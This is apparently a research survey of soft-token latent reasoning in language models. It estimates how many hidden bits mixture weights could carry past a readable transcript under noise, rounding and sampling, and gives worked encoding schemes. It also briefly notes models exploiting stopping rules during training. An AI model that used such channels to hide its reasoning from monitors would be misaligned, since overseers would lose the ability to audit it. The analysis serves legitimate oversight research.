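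The first two columns also show exceptions to the claim of equal accuracy. Models trained on MATH or DeepScaleR, a collection of harder problems, scored four or five points higher on MATH-500 after hard training than after soft training. Soft training did better only when the models were trained on the easier GSM8K problems. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this was because hard training on GSM8K more than halved its original score of 44.4, while soft training left it almost unchanged. When Butt and colleagues sampled hard tokens at a temperature of 1, soft-trained models were in most cases less accurate on a single attempt than hard-trained ones.

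This is the best available evidence against hidden reasoning in soft-trained models, but it shows only that they can do without the mixture weights. Switching to hard tokens makes the model write a new chain from the beginning, and it may solve the problem by a different route. A model that used the weights in its soft runs but could do equally well in words would therefore pass the same test. Testing whether a model uses the weights would require replacing the soft tokens partway through a soft run and following what changed, as *The Illusion of Superposition?* did with single tokens in untrained models.

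The training also gave the weights little chance to become important. It lasted only 4,000 steps with two problems each, noise blurred every soft token, and the models had first learned from ordinary text, which is a sequence of single words. A model could also reason through most of the test problems adequately in words within 512 tokens. These conditions might not hold if a company trained a much larger model for months on problems at the limit of its ability.

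### Adding the noise to the probabilities instead

*SofT-GRPO* argues that Butt and colleagues put the noise in the wrong place. Many sets of weights lead to the same average embedding, so a successful noisy vector doesn't reveal which tokens deserved more weight. A random shift in thousands of dimensions also almost never lands on a point that a mixture of a few tokens could produce. The method therefore adds noise to the logarithms of the probabilities, before the averaging:

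gₖ = log pₖ + εₖ and yₖ = exp(gₖ/τ) / Σ exp(gⱼ/τ).

The εₖ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, and the yₖ are the new mixture weights, spread over at most five tokens. With Gumbel noise, the chance that token k has the largest g is exactly its probability pₖ, so the top token is a random draw from the model's predictions, as in ordinary sampling. The other tokens get smaller weights. Training uses a soft-token version of GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against others at the same problem. Because each token gets its own random draw, a successful chain changes the probabilities of every token in each mixture, not only the top one.

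With τ set at 0.1, one token usually receives most of the weight in a mixture. If two tokens are equally likely before the noise is added, the formula gives the lighter one more than a tenth of the weight in only about 11 per cent of draws. Training collapsed when the researchers raised τ to 0.25 or allowed less likely tokens into the mixture. They suggest that the model was then receiving soft tokens too unlike the embeddings it had been trained on. If they are right, the method works by keeping soft tokens close to hard ones.

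The SofT-GRPO researchers trained three models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems and compared them with models trained by ordinary GRPO. Averaged over five test sets, single-attempt accuracy was 0.13 points higher with SofT-GRPO and pass@32 was 2.19 points higher. Some of the pass@32 difference arose because ordinary GRPO lowered pass@32 on two of the models. The 3-billion-parameter Llama also had a slightly higher pass@32 when trained on hard tokens and run on soft ones (57.28 per cent) than when trained with SofT-GRPO (57.06).

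All the results for SofT-GRPO's own models come from soft decoding. Without a hard-token test like the one by Butt and colleagues, the small gains cannot show whether the models came to depend on their runner-up tokens. The length of the chains is also inconclusive. The Llama model averaged 712 tokens after SofT-GRPO and 5,254 after ordinary GRPO, at nearly equal accuracy, which might mean that each soft token contributed more to the reasoning. But the other two models used more tokens after SofT-GRPO than after ordinary GRPO.

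In a more suggestive example, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model was solving a grade-school problem when it produced a soft token whose two heaviest components were "No" and "Yeah". The researchers searched the untrained model's output on all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set and found no such mixture. They take this as a sign that the trained model was keeping two lines of reasoning open. A top-token transcript would show only the heavier word, so a reader would have no reason to suspect the other. But nobody replaced the mixture with either word alone to see what followed, so it is unknown whether the mixture affected the model's later reasoning. It may not even reflect two lines of reasoning, since "No" and "Yeah" can both open a remark that continues in the same way.

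### Soft tokens that replace several words

*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* presents Latent-SFT, which trains a model on mixtures made from written solutions. An encoder, built like the model, reads a solution in short pieces and condenses each piece into a hidden state. The output layer turns that state into probabilities, which become the weights of a soft token. So that the soft tokens hold enough information, the model is trained to write the rest of the solution from the question and the soft tokens so far, without seeing the earlier text. In a second stage, the model learns to produce the mixtures by itself.

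On four sets of school mathematics problems, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 55.8 per cent with about 10 soft tokens per problem. When trained on the written solutions instead, it averaged 53.8 per cent with about 57 hard tokens. Feeding back raw hidden states instead of mixtures lowered the average to 47.7 per cent, so keeping the inputs inside the hull of the token embeddings helped.

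The method also beat written reasoning on two harder test sets with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but the limit of about 4,000 tokens per chain favoured short chains. Written chains averaged 4,016 tokens on AIME 2024, so many must have reached the limit before finishing. Latent-SFT scored 19.2 per cent on AIME 2024 under this limit. The same base model, without further training, scored 55.7 per cent with hard tokens in the SofT-GRPO experiments, which allowed up to 32,768 tokens.

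The researchers wrote several alternative solutions to each grade-school problem and checked how much the soft tokens' mixtures supported the tokens of each one. On average, the support was spread over the equivalent of three or four solutions, and the second-best solution had more than 60 per cent as much support as the best. By a separate measure, each soft token typically covered more than one token of the written solution, though this measure counted tokens ranked far down the list of probabilities.

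The first measure probably exaggerates the number of separate lines of thought. Different solutions to a simple problem often share calculations. In the paper's example, two routes both include 20 × 0.5 = 10, so support for a shared number could count as evidence for both routes. Like the prompt-recovery experiments, these measures test whether the probabilities contain information, not whether later steps use it.

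Latent-SFT's short chains are better evidence that training teaches models to use the weights. Ten top tokens leave out most of a 57-token solution, and the training rewards the model for recovering the rest from the mixtures. Latent-SFT is therefore a more likely source of leakage than reinforcement learning with noise. However, it still lacks the decisive control of feeding the trained model only the top token of each mixture. The extra steps could help just by giving the model more computation before it answers, whatever they contain.

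### When weights stop standing for words

A list of tokens and weights describes a soft token completely, but it is only useful to a reader if the token "four" still represents the number four in the model's computation. Training can change what a token represents in two ways.

Training can change the embedding vectors. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "four" has the embedding (1, 0) and "thirty" has (0, 1). If training moves the vector for "four" to (0.2, 0.9), a mixture with 0.8 on "four" and 0.2 on "thirty" lies at (0.16, 0.92), close to the vector for "thirty", even though a log of the weights would still show 0.8 on "four".

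*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* describes Soft Latent Thinking, a method that leaves the vectors free to drift in this way. It mixes learned categories instead of words. Each category has a row that scores it and a vector that goes into the mixture, and both start as copies of the values for an ordinary token, chosen because it is common in mathematical text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts them independently of the model's real vocabulary. In an ordinary model, the embedding of "four" also has to work when the word appears in a prompt, which makes training less likely to give it another meaning. The copies appear only in the reasoning, so this constraint doesn't apply to them.

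The researchers report that the weights of these categories changed minimally during training. To test the effect of this change on AIME 2024, they restored the original values and kept the rest of the trained model. Single-attempt accuracy went from 28.7 to 28.3 per cent, and pass@32 went from 80.0 to 76.7 per cent, which is a difference of one problem in thirty. Replacing the categories with mixtures over the full ordinary vocabulary gave 29.5 and 80.0 per cent. The original words therefore remained a reasonable guide to what the categories did, at least after this amount of training. The paper doesn't directly measure what the vectors had come to mean.

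Training can also change how the rest of the model responds to vectors that stay the same. For example, reinforcement learning might teach a model that 0.7 "so" with 0.3 "let" means that its last attempt failed. Someone reading the log would see the correct words and weights but miss the message. In Soft Latent Thinking, adapting the layers mattered more than moving the categories. Training only the categories gave a pass@32 of 70.0 per cent, ten points lower than training both.

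Freezing the embedding table therefore keeps each token's embedding fixed, but the model can still learn to use the mixture weights differently. Latent-SFT freezes the vocabulary's parameters because its training targets are mixtures of embeddings. Neither Butt and colleagues nor *SofT-GRPO* states whether the embeddings could change. The training targets also offer some protection. Gozeten and colleagues and Latent-SFT specify which tokens should carry weight at each step, while reinforcement learning rewards the final answer regardless of what the weights mean. *SofT-GRPO* adds a small penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, which should slow any drift.

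The models that Butt and colleagues trained solved problems just as well when each step passed on a single ordinary word (a hard token). This is somewhat reassuring, because it would be hard to explain if the models' top tokens had lost their usual meanings.

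## Does adding noise close the channel?

Several methods add random noise to soft tokens while the model reasons. *LEPO* (2026), like Butt and colleagues, adds it to make the model explore during reinforcement learning. The noise also blurs the mixture weights, so it might limit leakage as a side effect. The published size of the noise is enough to estimate how much hidden information could get through.

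### From noise to bits

The signal-to-noise ratio, S/N, compares the variation that carries a message with the variation that noise adds. S is the average squared size of the signal, and N is the average squared size of the noise. When a sender transmits one number and the noise follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, Claude Shannon's formula gives the channel's capacity, the most information a receiver can reliably get from each transmission:

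C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits.

A ratio of 3 gives one bit, 15 gives two and 255 gives four. Doubling the noise's standard deviation (its typical size) divides the ratio by four, which removes about one bit when the ratio is high. A little noise therefore erases the fine digits of a weight, but only very strong noise removes the last bit.

### Gaussian noise on the embedding

Butt and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate to 0.33 times the "root-mean-square norm" of the token embeddings. That norm could mean the typical size of a single coordinate or the length of the whole vector. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose embeddings have 3,072 coordinates, the two readings differ by a factor of √3072, or about 55.

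On the first reading, if r is the typical size of a coordinate, an embedding has a length of about 55r. Two unrelated embeddings are roughly perpendicular, so the distance between them is about √2 times that length, or 78r. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.33r in any direction, so the two embeddings are about 237 standard deviations apart.

When the two tokens are mixed, raising the top token's weight from 0.5 to 1 moves the soft token along half of the line between them, a distance of 119 standard deviations of the noise. The transcript shows the same word throughout. If a code uses only points six standard deviations apart, noise pushes a point past the halfway mark to a neighbour about once in 370 transmissions. About 20 such points fit on this half of the line, which gives 4.3 hidden bits. Shannon's formula gives an upper limit of 5.9 bits for the same range.

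Information can still get through even though the noise vector is a third as long as an embedding. The noise spreads over 3,072 directions, and only the small part along the line between the two tokens' embeddings can obscure their weights. A receiver that knows both embeddings can ignore the rest.

The second reading gives a very different result:

| | A third of a typical coordinate | A third of the whole vector's length |
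|---|---|---|
| Length of the noise vector, in embedding lengths | 0.33 | 18 |
| Distance between two unrelated embeddings, in noise deviations | 237 | 4.3 |
| Distance covered as the top weight goes from 0.5 to 1 | 119 | 2.1 |
| Hidden bits from two known tokens | about 4 | at most 0.55 |

The paper's appendix describes how Butt and colleagues chose the factor of 0.33 but does not define the norm further. The main text says the noise should be "a bit smaller than the embeddings", which fits only the first reading.

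Their test results also support it. On GSM8K, the untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 70.5 per cent when each reasoning step was practically a single token, and 69.3 per cent when noise was added to each step. Under the second reading, each wrong token would have a 1.6 per cent chance of lying closer to the noisy vector than the right one, so in a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, some 2,000 would lie closer at every step. A model would be very unlikely to lose only 1.2 points under those conditions.

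The estimate of 4 bits assumes that the two embeddings are unrelated. If their cosine similarity were 0.5, they would lie 168 deviations apart, and the number of levels would fall from 20 to 14, or 3.8 bits. The estimate also assumes that the receiver already knows which two tokens are in the mixture. If the receiver doesn't know the runner-up token, its identity can carry up to 17 more bits. Even at a weight of only 0.05, replacing one runner-up with another moves the soft token by about 12 deviations, which is enough to pick the right one out of the whole vocabulary nearly every time.

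These figures describe an ideal receiver. The experiments on untrained models suggest that a language model's layers read mixtures far less precisely, so the noise does not limit such a model.

### Gumbel noise on the probabilities

Wu and colleagues use noise to stop Soft Thinking from behaving like greedy decoding. Like *SofT-GRPO*, their method, Stochastic Soft Thinking, adds Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities before a softmax with temperature τ. They tried values of τ from 0.3 to 0.9 and settled on 0.5.

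For two tokens, the ratio of the new weights y₁ and y₂ is

log(y₁/y₂) = (log(p₁/p₂) + ε₁ − ε₂)/τ.

The difference between two Gumbel draws follows the logistic distribution, which resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails and has a standard deviation of about 1.8. Noise of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the ratio of the two probabilities by about six. If the model's two probabilities are equal, the noisy ratio before the division by τ falls between 1 to 39 and 39 to 1 in 95 per cent of draws. A receiver could detect only several-fold differences, so it could not tell a weight of 0.6 from one of 0.7. The temperature does not change this, because it scales the signal and the noise equally.

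If the model can set the ratio anywhere between 19:1 and 1:19, the noisy weights can convey at most 0.95 bits about it, including whatever the printed word already reveals. Gumbel noise therefore limits a two-token code much more tightly than Butt and colleagues' Gaussian noise does.

However, the noise blurs the tokens' proportions but not their identities. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that sorting tokens by their noisy scores is equivalent to drawing them one at a time, without replacement, from the model's predictions. A Gumbel soft token is therefore like a short series of sampled words, and the transcript prints only the first. If "four" and "thirty" are equally likely and τ is 0.5, then in half of all draws the unprinted word has more than a tenth of the weight.

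This would be an awkward way to hide a message, because the noise also determines which word is printed. If the hidden word and the cover word were equally likely, the hidden word would be printed half the time. Making the cover word nine times as likely would reduce this to one time in ten, but at τ = 0.5 the hidden word would then get only about 1 per cent of the weight in a typical draw.

The noise can also make a run harder to audit. An auditor who reruns the model to recover the weights also needs the random draws or the seed that generated them. A mixture that arises by chance and shifts the model towards a different continuation also counts as leakage, because the transcript doesn't show it, even though the model didn't compute it.

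Adding noise to the scores of the whole vocabulary can overwhelm the model's ranking of tokens. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, flattened the scores of about 150,000 tokens before adding Gumbel noise and got incoherent output. It avoided this by first keeping only the 20 most likely tokens. Butt and colleagues saw a similar problem when they moved their Gaussian noise from the embeddings to the scores. After soft training with noise on every score, the small Llama model got 60.0 per cent on GSM8K, below the 71.0 per cent it scored before that training. Noise on only the five highest scores gave 72.8 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent for noise on the embeddings.

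### Results of Stochastic Soft Thinking

Wu and colleagues compared the noisy versions with ordinary sampling on the eight benchmarks they had used for plain Soft Thinking. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Sampled text | Soft Thinking | With Dirichlet noise | With Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 71.50 | 78.36 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 80.06 | 81.39 | 83.63 |
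| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 79.21 | 83.12 | 84.62 |

A preprint of the paper lists average scores with Gumbel noise of 83.04 for QwQ-32B and 83.41 for Skywork, but the eight scores in those rows average 83.63 and 84.62. With either set of averages, Gumbel noise scored higher than sampled text on all three models.

Most of the improvement over plain Soft Thinking probably comes from restoring ordinary sampling, since the top token of a Gumbel mixture is a random draw from the model's predictions. The mixture can account only for the remaining lead over sampled text, 1.0 to 1.7 points. On QwQ-32B, half of that lead comes from ten more correct answers on 198 science questions. The results suggest that noisy mixtures do no harm in large models, but are weak evidence that the runner-up tokens help.

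The Dirichlet version draws a new set of weights whose average equals the model's own probabilities. A scale γ controls how far the draws stray. For a token with probability p, the standard deviation of the new weight is

√(p(1 − p)/(γ + 1)).

At Wu and colleagues' setting of γ = 4, a weight of 0.5 varies by about 0.22 in either direction. A single step could therefore distinguish an even mixture from one almost entirely on one token, but little in between. A larger γ reduces the noise, so finer differences remain detectable; at γ = 1,000, the same weight varies by only 0.016. A small γ puts almost all the weight on one token. Wu and colleagues found no setting that made mixtures both highly random and evenly spread, and they suggest this is why Dirichlet noise performed worse than Gumbel noise.

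### Repeating a message and spreading it out

A chain of soft tokens can carry hidden information reliably even when a single token can't. The noise is independent from step to step, so averaging n copies of the same value divides the noise by √n. Under the second reading of Butt and colleagues' noise, top weights of 0.5 and 1 are only 2.1 standard deviations apart, too close for a reliable code. Averaging nine repetitions increases the separation to 6.4 standard deviations. At nine steps per bit, a chain of 512 steps, the longest that Butt and colleagues allowed, could carry 56 hidden bits. Shannon's limit for the same chain is about 280 bits. Under the more likely first reading, each step could carry 4.3 bits, or about 2,200 bits over 512 steps.

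To repeat a value, a model has to produce it again at later steps, which attention to earlier states makes possible in principle.

Relaying a value is harder, because errors accumulate when each step reads a weight from the previous soft token and writes it into the next. After 100 steps the combined noise is ten times as large as in a single step, and the 20 distinguishable levels in the two-token example fall to about two. Hard tokens do not have this problem, because choosing a token completely discards any noise below a threshold. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) added Gaussian noise to both kinds of reasoning and found that the accuracy of written chains stayed flat until the noise reached that threshold, while the accuracy of reasoning in hidden vectors began to fall at the smallest noise level. A soft-token code could gain similar protection if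 the model learned to round each weight to the nearest of a few levels before passing it on.

A message can also use many tokens within one step. Each extra token adds a direction in which the soft token can move, and Gaussian noise of a given size affects each direction separately. On the assumptions of the two-token example, an embedding is about 168 deviations long, or 28 steps of six deviations. The number of distinguishable mixtures of k known tokens with the same top token is then roughly

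28^(k−1) / (√k × (k−1)!),

where (k−1)! is the product of the whole numbers up to k−1.

| Tokens in the mixture | Distinguishable mixtures | Hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 226 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 11,000 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 9 million | 23 |
| 15 | 540 million | 29 |

A mixture of fifteen tokens could carry more hidden information through this noise than the 17 bits an ordinary hard token carries. The formula divides the volume of the possible mixtures by the volume of one grid cell, so it is a rough guide for the larger numbers. It also assumes that the model can set all the weights independently and that its layers can read them.

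### Codes that adapt to noise

A model trained with noise could learn codes that withstand it. The best evidence comes from older research in which small neural networks, called agents, learn to send each other messages to solve a shared task.

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster and colleagues let agents exchange real numbers during training but reduced each number to a single bit afterward. In training, the researchers added Gaussian noise to each number and then squeezed the result into the range from 0 to 1. The noise made the agents' messages split into two well-separated groups instead of clustering in the middle of the range. The researchers estimate that when the noise has a standard deviation above 2, only two values remain reliably distinguishable, so the channel carries one bit.

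Another of their experiments used a task that needs more than one bit. Two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to work out the other's digit, which takes four bits to identify. In the five-step version, the agents could exchange four messages, so one bit per message was enough. With a noise deviation of 0.5, their performance did not drop when the researchers cut each message to a single bit. In the two-step version, they had only one message, and cutting it to one bit reduced their performance to about 70 per cent of its level in training. Despite the noise, they had learned to encode extra information in the message's exact numerical value.

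Enough noise stopped this packing even where it would have earned a higher reward. The amount needed depended on how much the agents could gain from the extra information. For soft tokens, this suggests that noise that looks sufficient on easy problems may be too weak on problems where the printed words cannot carry everything the model needs.

Agents can also learn to use redundancy. Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, trained one agent to describe a photograph to another, which had to pick it out from a set of candidates. Each message had ten symbols from an alphabet of 20, and the channel randomly replaced some of them with a blank. The sender found out whether the other agent chose correctly, but not which symbols were missing. The agents still learned messages that worked at several levels of noise, as well as without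 noise. The messages had spare capacity, since ten symbols can hold 43 bits and identifying one of a million photographs takes only 20.

This training signal is similar to the one Butt and colleagues used, a reward for the final answer. But these agents learned their codes from scratch, for tasks they could not solve without communicating. A language model already has a working code in ordinary words, and Butt and colleagues' models lost no accuracy when they switched back to it.

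Adaptation to noise might even make reasoning more legible. The points farthest apart in the embedding hull are its corners, which are the embeddings of single tokens. A model trained to send a robust signal, with no incentive to hide it, could therefore move towards mixtures dominated by one token, and the transcript shows that token. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021), a later paper on agents, used noise for a similar purpose, combining Gaussian and Gumbel noise to push messages towards separate symbols. This reasoning would fail if training also rewarded the printed text for looking a certain way, because a model can change the weights without changing the text. For example, top weights of 0.5 and 1 on "four" print the same word but differ by 119 standard deviations of Butt and colleagues' noise.

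### What noise costs in accuracy

Butt and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama at four noise strengths. They used fuzzy tokens, which are nearly single tokens before the noise is added, so the experiment shows how much noise the training can tolerate but not how well the model reads mixtures. The second column gives the result of the two-token calculation for each strength, and the third gives GSM8K accuracy after training, measured with hard tokens and no noise.

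| Noise as a multiple of a typical coordinate | Hidden bits from two known tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 75.5% |
| 0.33 | 4.3 | 76.7% |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 78.1% |
| 3.0 | 1.1 | 65.4% |

At the highest setting, the model finished below its untrained score of 71.4 per cent, yet two known tokens could still carry about one hidden bit. Increasing this kind of noise would therefore ruin the training before it closed the channel. Raising the noise from 0.33 to 1.0, however, would remove a bit and a half with no apparent harm to training.

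Noise during use affected some models much more than others. After soft training on GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 74.5 per cent on that test with noiseless soft tokens and 74.1 per cent with noise. The same noise reduced the 8-billion-parameter version's score from 81.6 to 69.0 per cent, so training had not made that model robust to noise.

Experiments with hidden vectors also give mixed results. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) gradually replaced Coconut's reasoning vectors with noise. With five attempts per problem, the model solved 39.2 per cent of GSM8K problems with its vectors intact and 12.6 per cent with pure noise instead. It therefore needed something in the vectors for most of the problems it could solve. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) found that a model that writes computer programs depended much less on its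 vectors. Strong noise left them almost perpendicular to the originals, but the share of correct programs fell only from 86.0 to 83.6 per cent. The exact text of the programs changed far more often. The paper takes this as a sign that similar vectors lead to equally good programs, though a model that relied little on its vectors could give the same result.

*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) found a range of noise levels that did little harm. A LLaMA model lost 0.75 points of accuracy at a noise deviation of 1, two points at 2 and 10.5 points at 4. Even noise that left accuracy almost unchanged made some answers vary between reruns, so steady average accuracy does not mean the noise had no effect on the reasoning.

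Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DLaR* that a fixed amount of noise is a poor choice because it disrupts confident steps and allows too little exploration at uncertain ones. They retrained several methods on two small models under the same conditions. The table gives average percentage accuracy on four mathematics test sets, with one attempt per problem.

| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
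|---|---|---|
| None, hard tokens | 19.4 | 32.0 |
| Hard tokens | 21.5 | 40.7 |
| Soft tokens, Gaussian noise | 19.8 | 42.3 |
| Soft tokens, Gumbel noise (*SofT-GRPO*) | 21.8 | 43.6 |
| Soft tokens, adjusted Gumbel noise (*DLaR*) | 27.9 | 46.8 |

Adding Gumbel noise without training lowered the Qwen model's average from 32.0 to 28.9 per cent, in contrast to Wu and colleagues' results with much larger models. Most of that drop came from four problems in a set of 40.

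Luo and colleagues lower the Gumbel temperature τ from 0.35 to 0.02 over the course of training, which they describe as reducing the noise. The draws stay just as random, but the mixtures become almost single tokens. At the end of the schedule, the lighter of two equally likely tokens gets more than a tenth of the weight in only 2 or 3 per cent of draws, compared with 37 per cent or more at the start. Without this schedule, their averages fell to 21.1 and 45.3 per cent. The most accurate method in their comparison therefore moves towards soft tokens that leave very little out of the transcript.

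## Does rounding the weights or sampling a few tokens close the channel?

A program can also limit the channel by allowing fewer mixtures. It could round the mixture weights to a few fixed levels, or draw a few tokens at random and average their embeddings. A mixture carries information in both its choice of tokens and their weights. Rounding restricts the weights, but the model can still choose the tokens freely.

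### Counting rounded mixtures

Suppose the program rounds every weight to a multiple of one sixteenth. A mixture of five given tokens is then a way of sharing sixteen equal parts among five tokens, some of which may get nothing. Lay the sixteen parts in a row and add four dividers to mark where one token's share ends and the next begins. Parts and dividers together fill 20 places, and any four of those can hold the dividers, so the number of mixtures is

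(20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 4,845,

or about 12.2 bits. The printed word shows which of the five tokens has the most weight, which is worth at most 2.3 bits. If the model used all the mixtures equally often, about 10 bits would stay out of the transcript.

| Weights rounded to multiples of | Mixtures of five given tokens | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a hard token) | 5 | 2.3 |
| 1/2 | 15 | 3.9 |
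| 1/4 | 70 | 6.1 |
| 1/8 | 495 | 9.0 |
| 1/16 | 4,845 | 12.2 |
| 1/32 | 58,905 | 15.8 |

These counts assume the five tokens are fixed. There are about 2^79 ways to choose five tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000, and rounding barely affects that choice. For each choice, 1,365 of the rounded mixtures give every token a weight of at least one sixteenth. Tokens and weights together can therefore carry about 90 bits, only 10 of them from the weights. This is an upper limit because it assumes the model can produce all of these mixtures.

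Rounding removes tokens with very small weights. If weights are rounded to the nearest sixteenth, a token with a weight below 1/32 disappears, so a reasoning step whose top token has a weight above about 0.97 becomes an ordinary hard token. Coarser rounding removes runner-up tokens with larger weights, and the channel closes completely only when the rounding is so coarse that one token always gets all the weight.

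Even a code written in the weights can survive rounding. In the code from *MUX*, "5+3=8" has weights of 16/31, 8/31, 4/31, 2/31 and 1/31. Rounded to sixteenths, these become 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 parts, which loses only the order of "=" and "8". Under Suleymanzade and colleagues' test, recovery is safe if the error is less than half the smallest gap between two mixtures. For five tokens whose weights halve from one to the next, that limit is 1/62. Rounding to thirty-seconds moves a weight by at most 1/64, so every five-token span, which can hold up to 86 bits, would remain recoverable.

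Rounding could even help a model relay a hidden value through many soft tokens, because it removes errors smaller than half a rounding step before they build up.

### Ordinary low precision and fixed lists of vectors

Many models already run in 16-bit formats, but these restrict the weights much less than rounding to sixteenths does. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, and smaller numbers are closer together. Even a uniform step of 1/256 would allow 186 million mixtures of five given tokens, or 27.5 bits.

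The format also rounds each coordinate of the soft token separately. If the top token's embedding is 0.5 at one coordinate and the runner-up's is 0.3, the mixture there moves from 0.4 to 0.5 as the top token's weight rises from 0.5 to 1, passing through about 51 bfloat16 values. Other coordinates change value at different weights. If 2,560 coordinates each changed 51 times, all at different points, the whole vector would take about 130,000 values, or 17 bits, provided the program calculated the weights finely enough. Liu and colleagues similarly count capacity over all the coordinates together, but they add that the usable amount depends on how well a model can write and read the vectors.

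A stricter method rounds the whole vector at once. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) turns images of written reasoning into vectors and replaces each vector with an entry from a learned list. With a list of 4,096 entries, for example, each step could carry at most 12 bits, with nothing further hidden in the choice of tokens. The entries are not words, so the researchers also train a decoder to translate them into text. Early in training, the decoder receives both the original vectors and the entries that replace them, but by the end it receives only the entries.

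### How Multiplex Thinking builds a soft token

*Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) limits the mixture by sampling. At each reasoning step, the program draws K tokens independently from the model's next-token probabilities and combines their embeddings. If K is 3 and the draws are "four", "four" and "thirty", a plain average is two thirds "four" and one third "thirty". With K = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and as K grows the average approaches the full mixture of Soft Thinking.

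Averaging K draws randomly rounds each weight to a multiple of 1/K, and the rounded weight is correct on average. Gozeten and colleagues, who used the same procedure on their small models, call the result an unbiased but noisy estimate of the full mixture. When the model is confident, the draws often all give the same token. With K = 3, a token with a probability of 0.9 fills all three draws 73 per cent of the time, and the soft token is then simply that token's embedding.

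By default, Tang and colleagues do not use the plain average. They keep only the tokens that came up and weight them by the model's own probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. In the earlier multiplication example, "four" had a probability of 0.495 and "thirty" 0.315, so a draw containing both gives weights of 0.61 and 0.39. (Read literally, the paper's formula would triple the embedding when all three draws agree. The text describes that case as an ordinary token, so the figures here follow the text.)

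Sampling makes reinforcement learning straightforward. The draws are independent, so the probability of a soft token is the product of the probabilities of its draws, and training can make the draws in successful chains more likely. Tang and colleagues trained two DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with K = 3. Each of the 300 training steps used 128 problems, with eight attempts per problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response.

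Reasoning ends when the end marker becomes the most likely token. Tang and colleagues avoided confidence-based stopping rules like the one in Soft Thinking because they had found that models tended to exploit such rules during training and then produced incoherent text. This suggests that reinforcement learning can reshape a model's mixtures when part of the program depends on how spread out they are.

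### Accuracy, and the effect of K

The table gives single-attempt accuracy averaged over six mathematics test sets, each of which Tang and colleagues ran 64 times.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tokens, no training | 29.77% | 35.77% |
| Stochastic Soft Thinking, no training | 30.98% | 40.27% |
| Multiplex Thinking, no training | not reported | 40.47% |
| Hard tokens, trained | 30.52% | 37.73% |
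| Multiplex Thinking, trained | 31.38% | 41.55% |

Trained Multiplex Thinking had or tied for the best score in 11 of the 12 comparisons with the two hard-token methods and Stochastic Soft Thinking. On the smaller model, its average lead over trained hard tokens was less than a point. On the larger model, the lead was 3.8 points, but it was already 4.7 points before training, so training did not create the advantage. Training added 1.1 points to Multiplex Thinking and 2.0 to hard tokens.

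Much of that advantage may come from shorter chains. The 7-billion-parameter model scored only 15.7 per cent on AIME 2024 with hard tokens and a 4,096-token limit, compared with 55.7 per cent for a DeepSeek model of the same size under the longer limit in *SofT-GRPO*. Many chains here must have hit the limit before reaching an answer, which favours any method that finishes sooner. When Tang and colleagues raised the limit for untrained hard tokens to 5,120, the average rose from 35.8 to 39.6 per cent, within a point of untrained Multiplex Thinking at 4,096. They take this as evidence that each soft token contributes more to the reasoning. They may be right, but soft tokens could also shorten a chain by reducing hesitation in the reasoning, whether or not the model uses the alternatives they contain.

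The results for many attempts are harder to explain by length alone. On AIME 2025, the model trained with hard tokens levelled off at about 40 per cent of problems solved at least once, while Multiplex Thinking reached about 55 per cent with 1,024 attempts. The hard-token model's predictions also lost more variety in training, with their entropy falling by 9.4 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent for Multiplex Thinking at K = 3.

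Most of the benefit came from the second draw. On AMC 2023, the larger model scored 44.7 per cent with K = 1, 49.6 with K = 2 and 50.7 with K = 3, and going from three draws to six made little difference. Gozeten and colleagues found a similar limit when they applied reinforcement learning to a tiny hard-token model on the sign problem. Its accuracy reached 49.01 per cent with one draw per step, 52.60 with three and 49.69 with six. One draw is ordinary hard-token training, so averaging three draws added only 3.6 points.

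### What a model could send through the draws

For soft tokens that are plain averages of K sampled tokens, Tang and colleagues count all ordered sequences of K tokens, which gives 51.6 bits for K = 3 and a vocabulary of 152,000. An average doesn't record the order of the draws, so there are only about a sixth as many different soft tokens, which reduces the figure to 49 bits.

| Draws per step (K) | Possible soft tokens, in bits | Chance that two equally likely tokens both appear |
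|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 | 0% |
| 2 | 33.4 | 50% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 75% |
| 6 | 93.8 | 97% |

Much of this variety comes from chance. The model sets the probabilities, but the sampling program draws the tokens, so the model cannot simply determine which of the 2^49 outcomes occurs. If it gives two tokens a probability of one half each, one of them will be missing from the mixture a quarter of the time. A token with a probability of 0.1 appears in only 27 per cent of steps.

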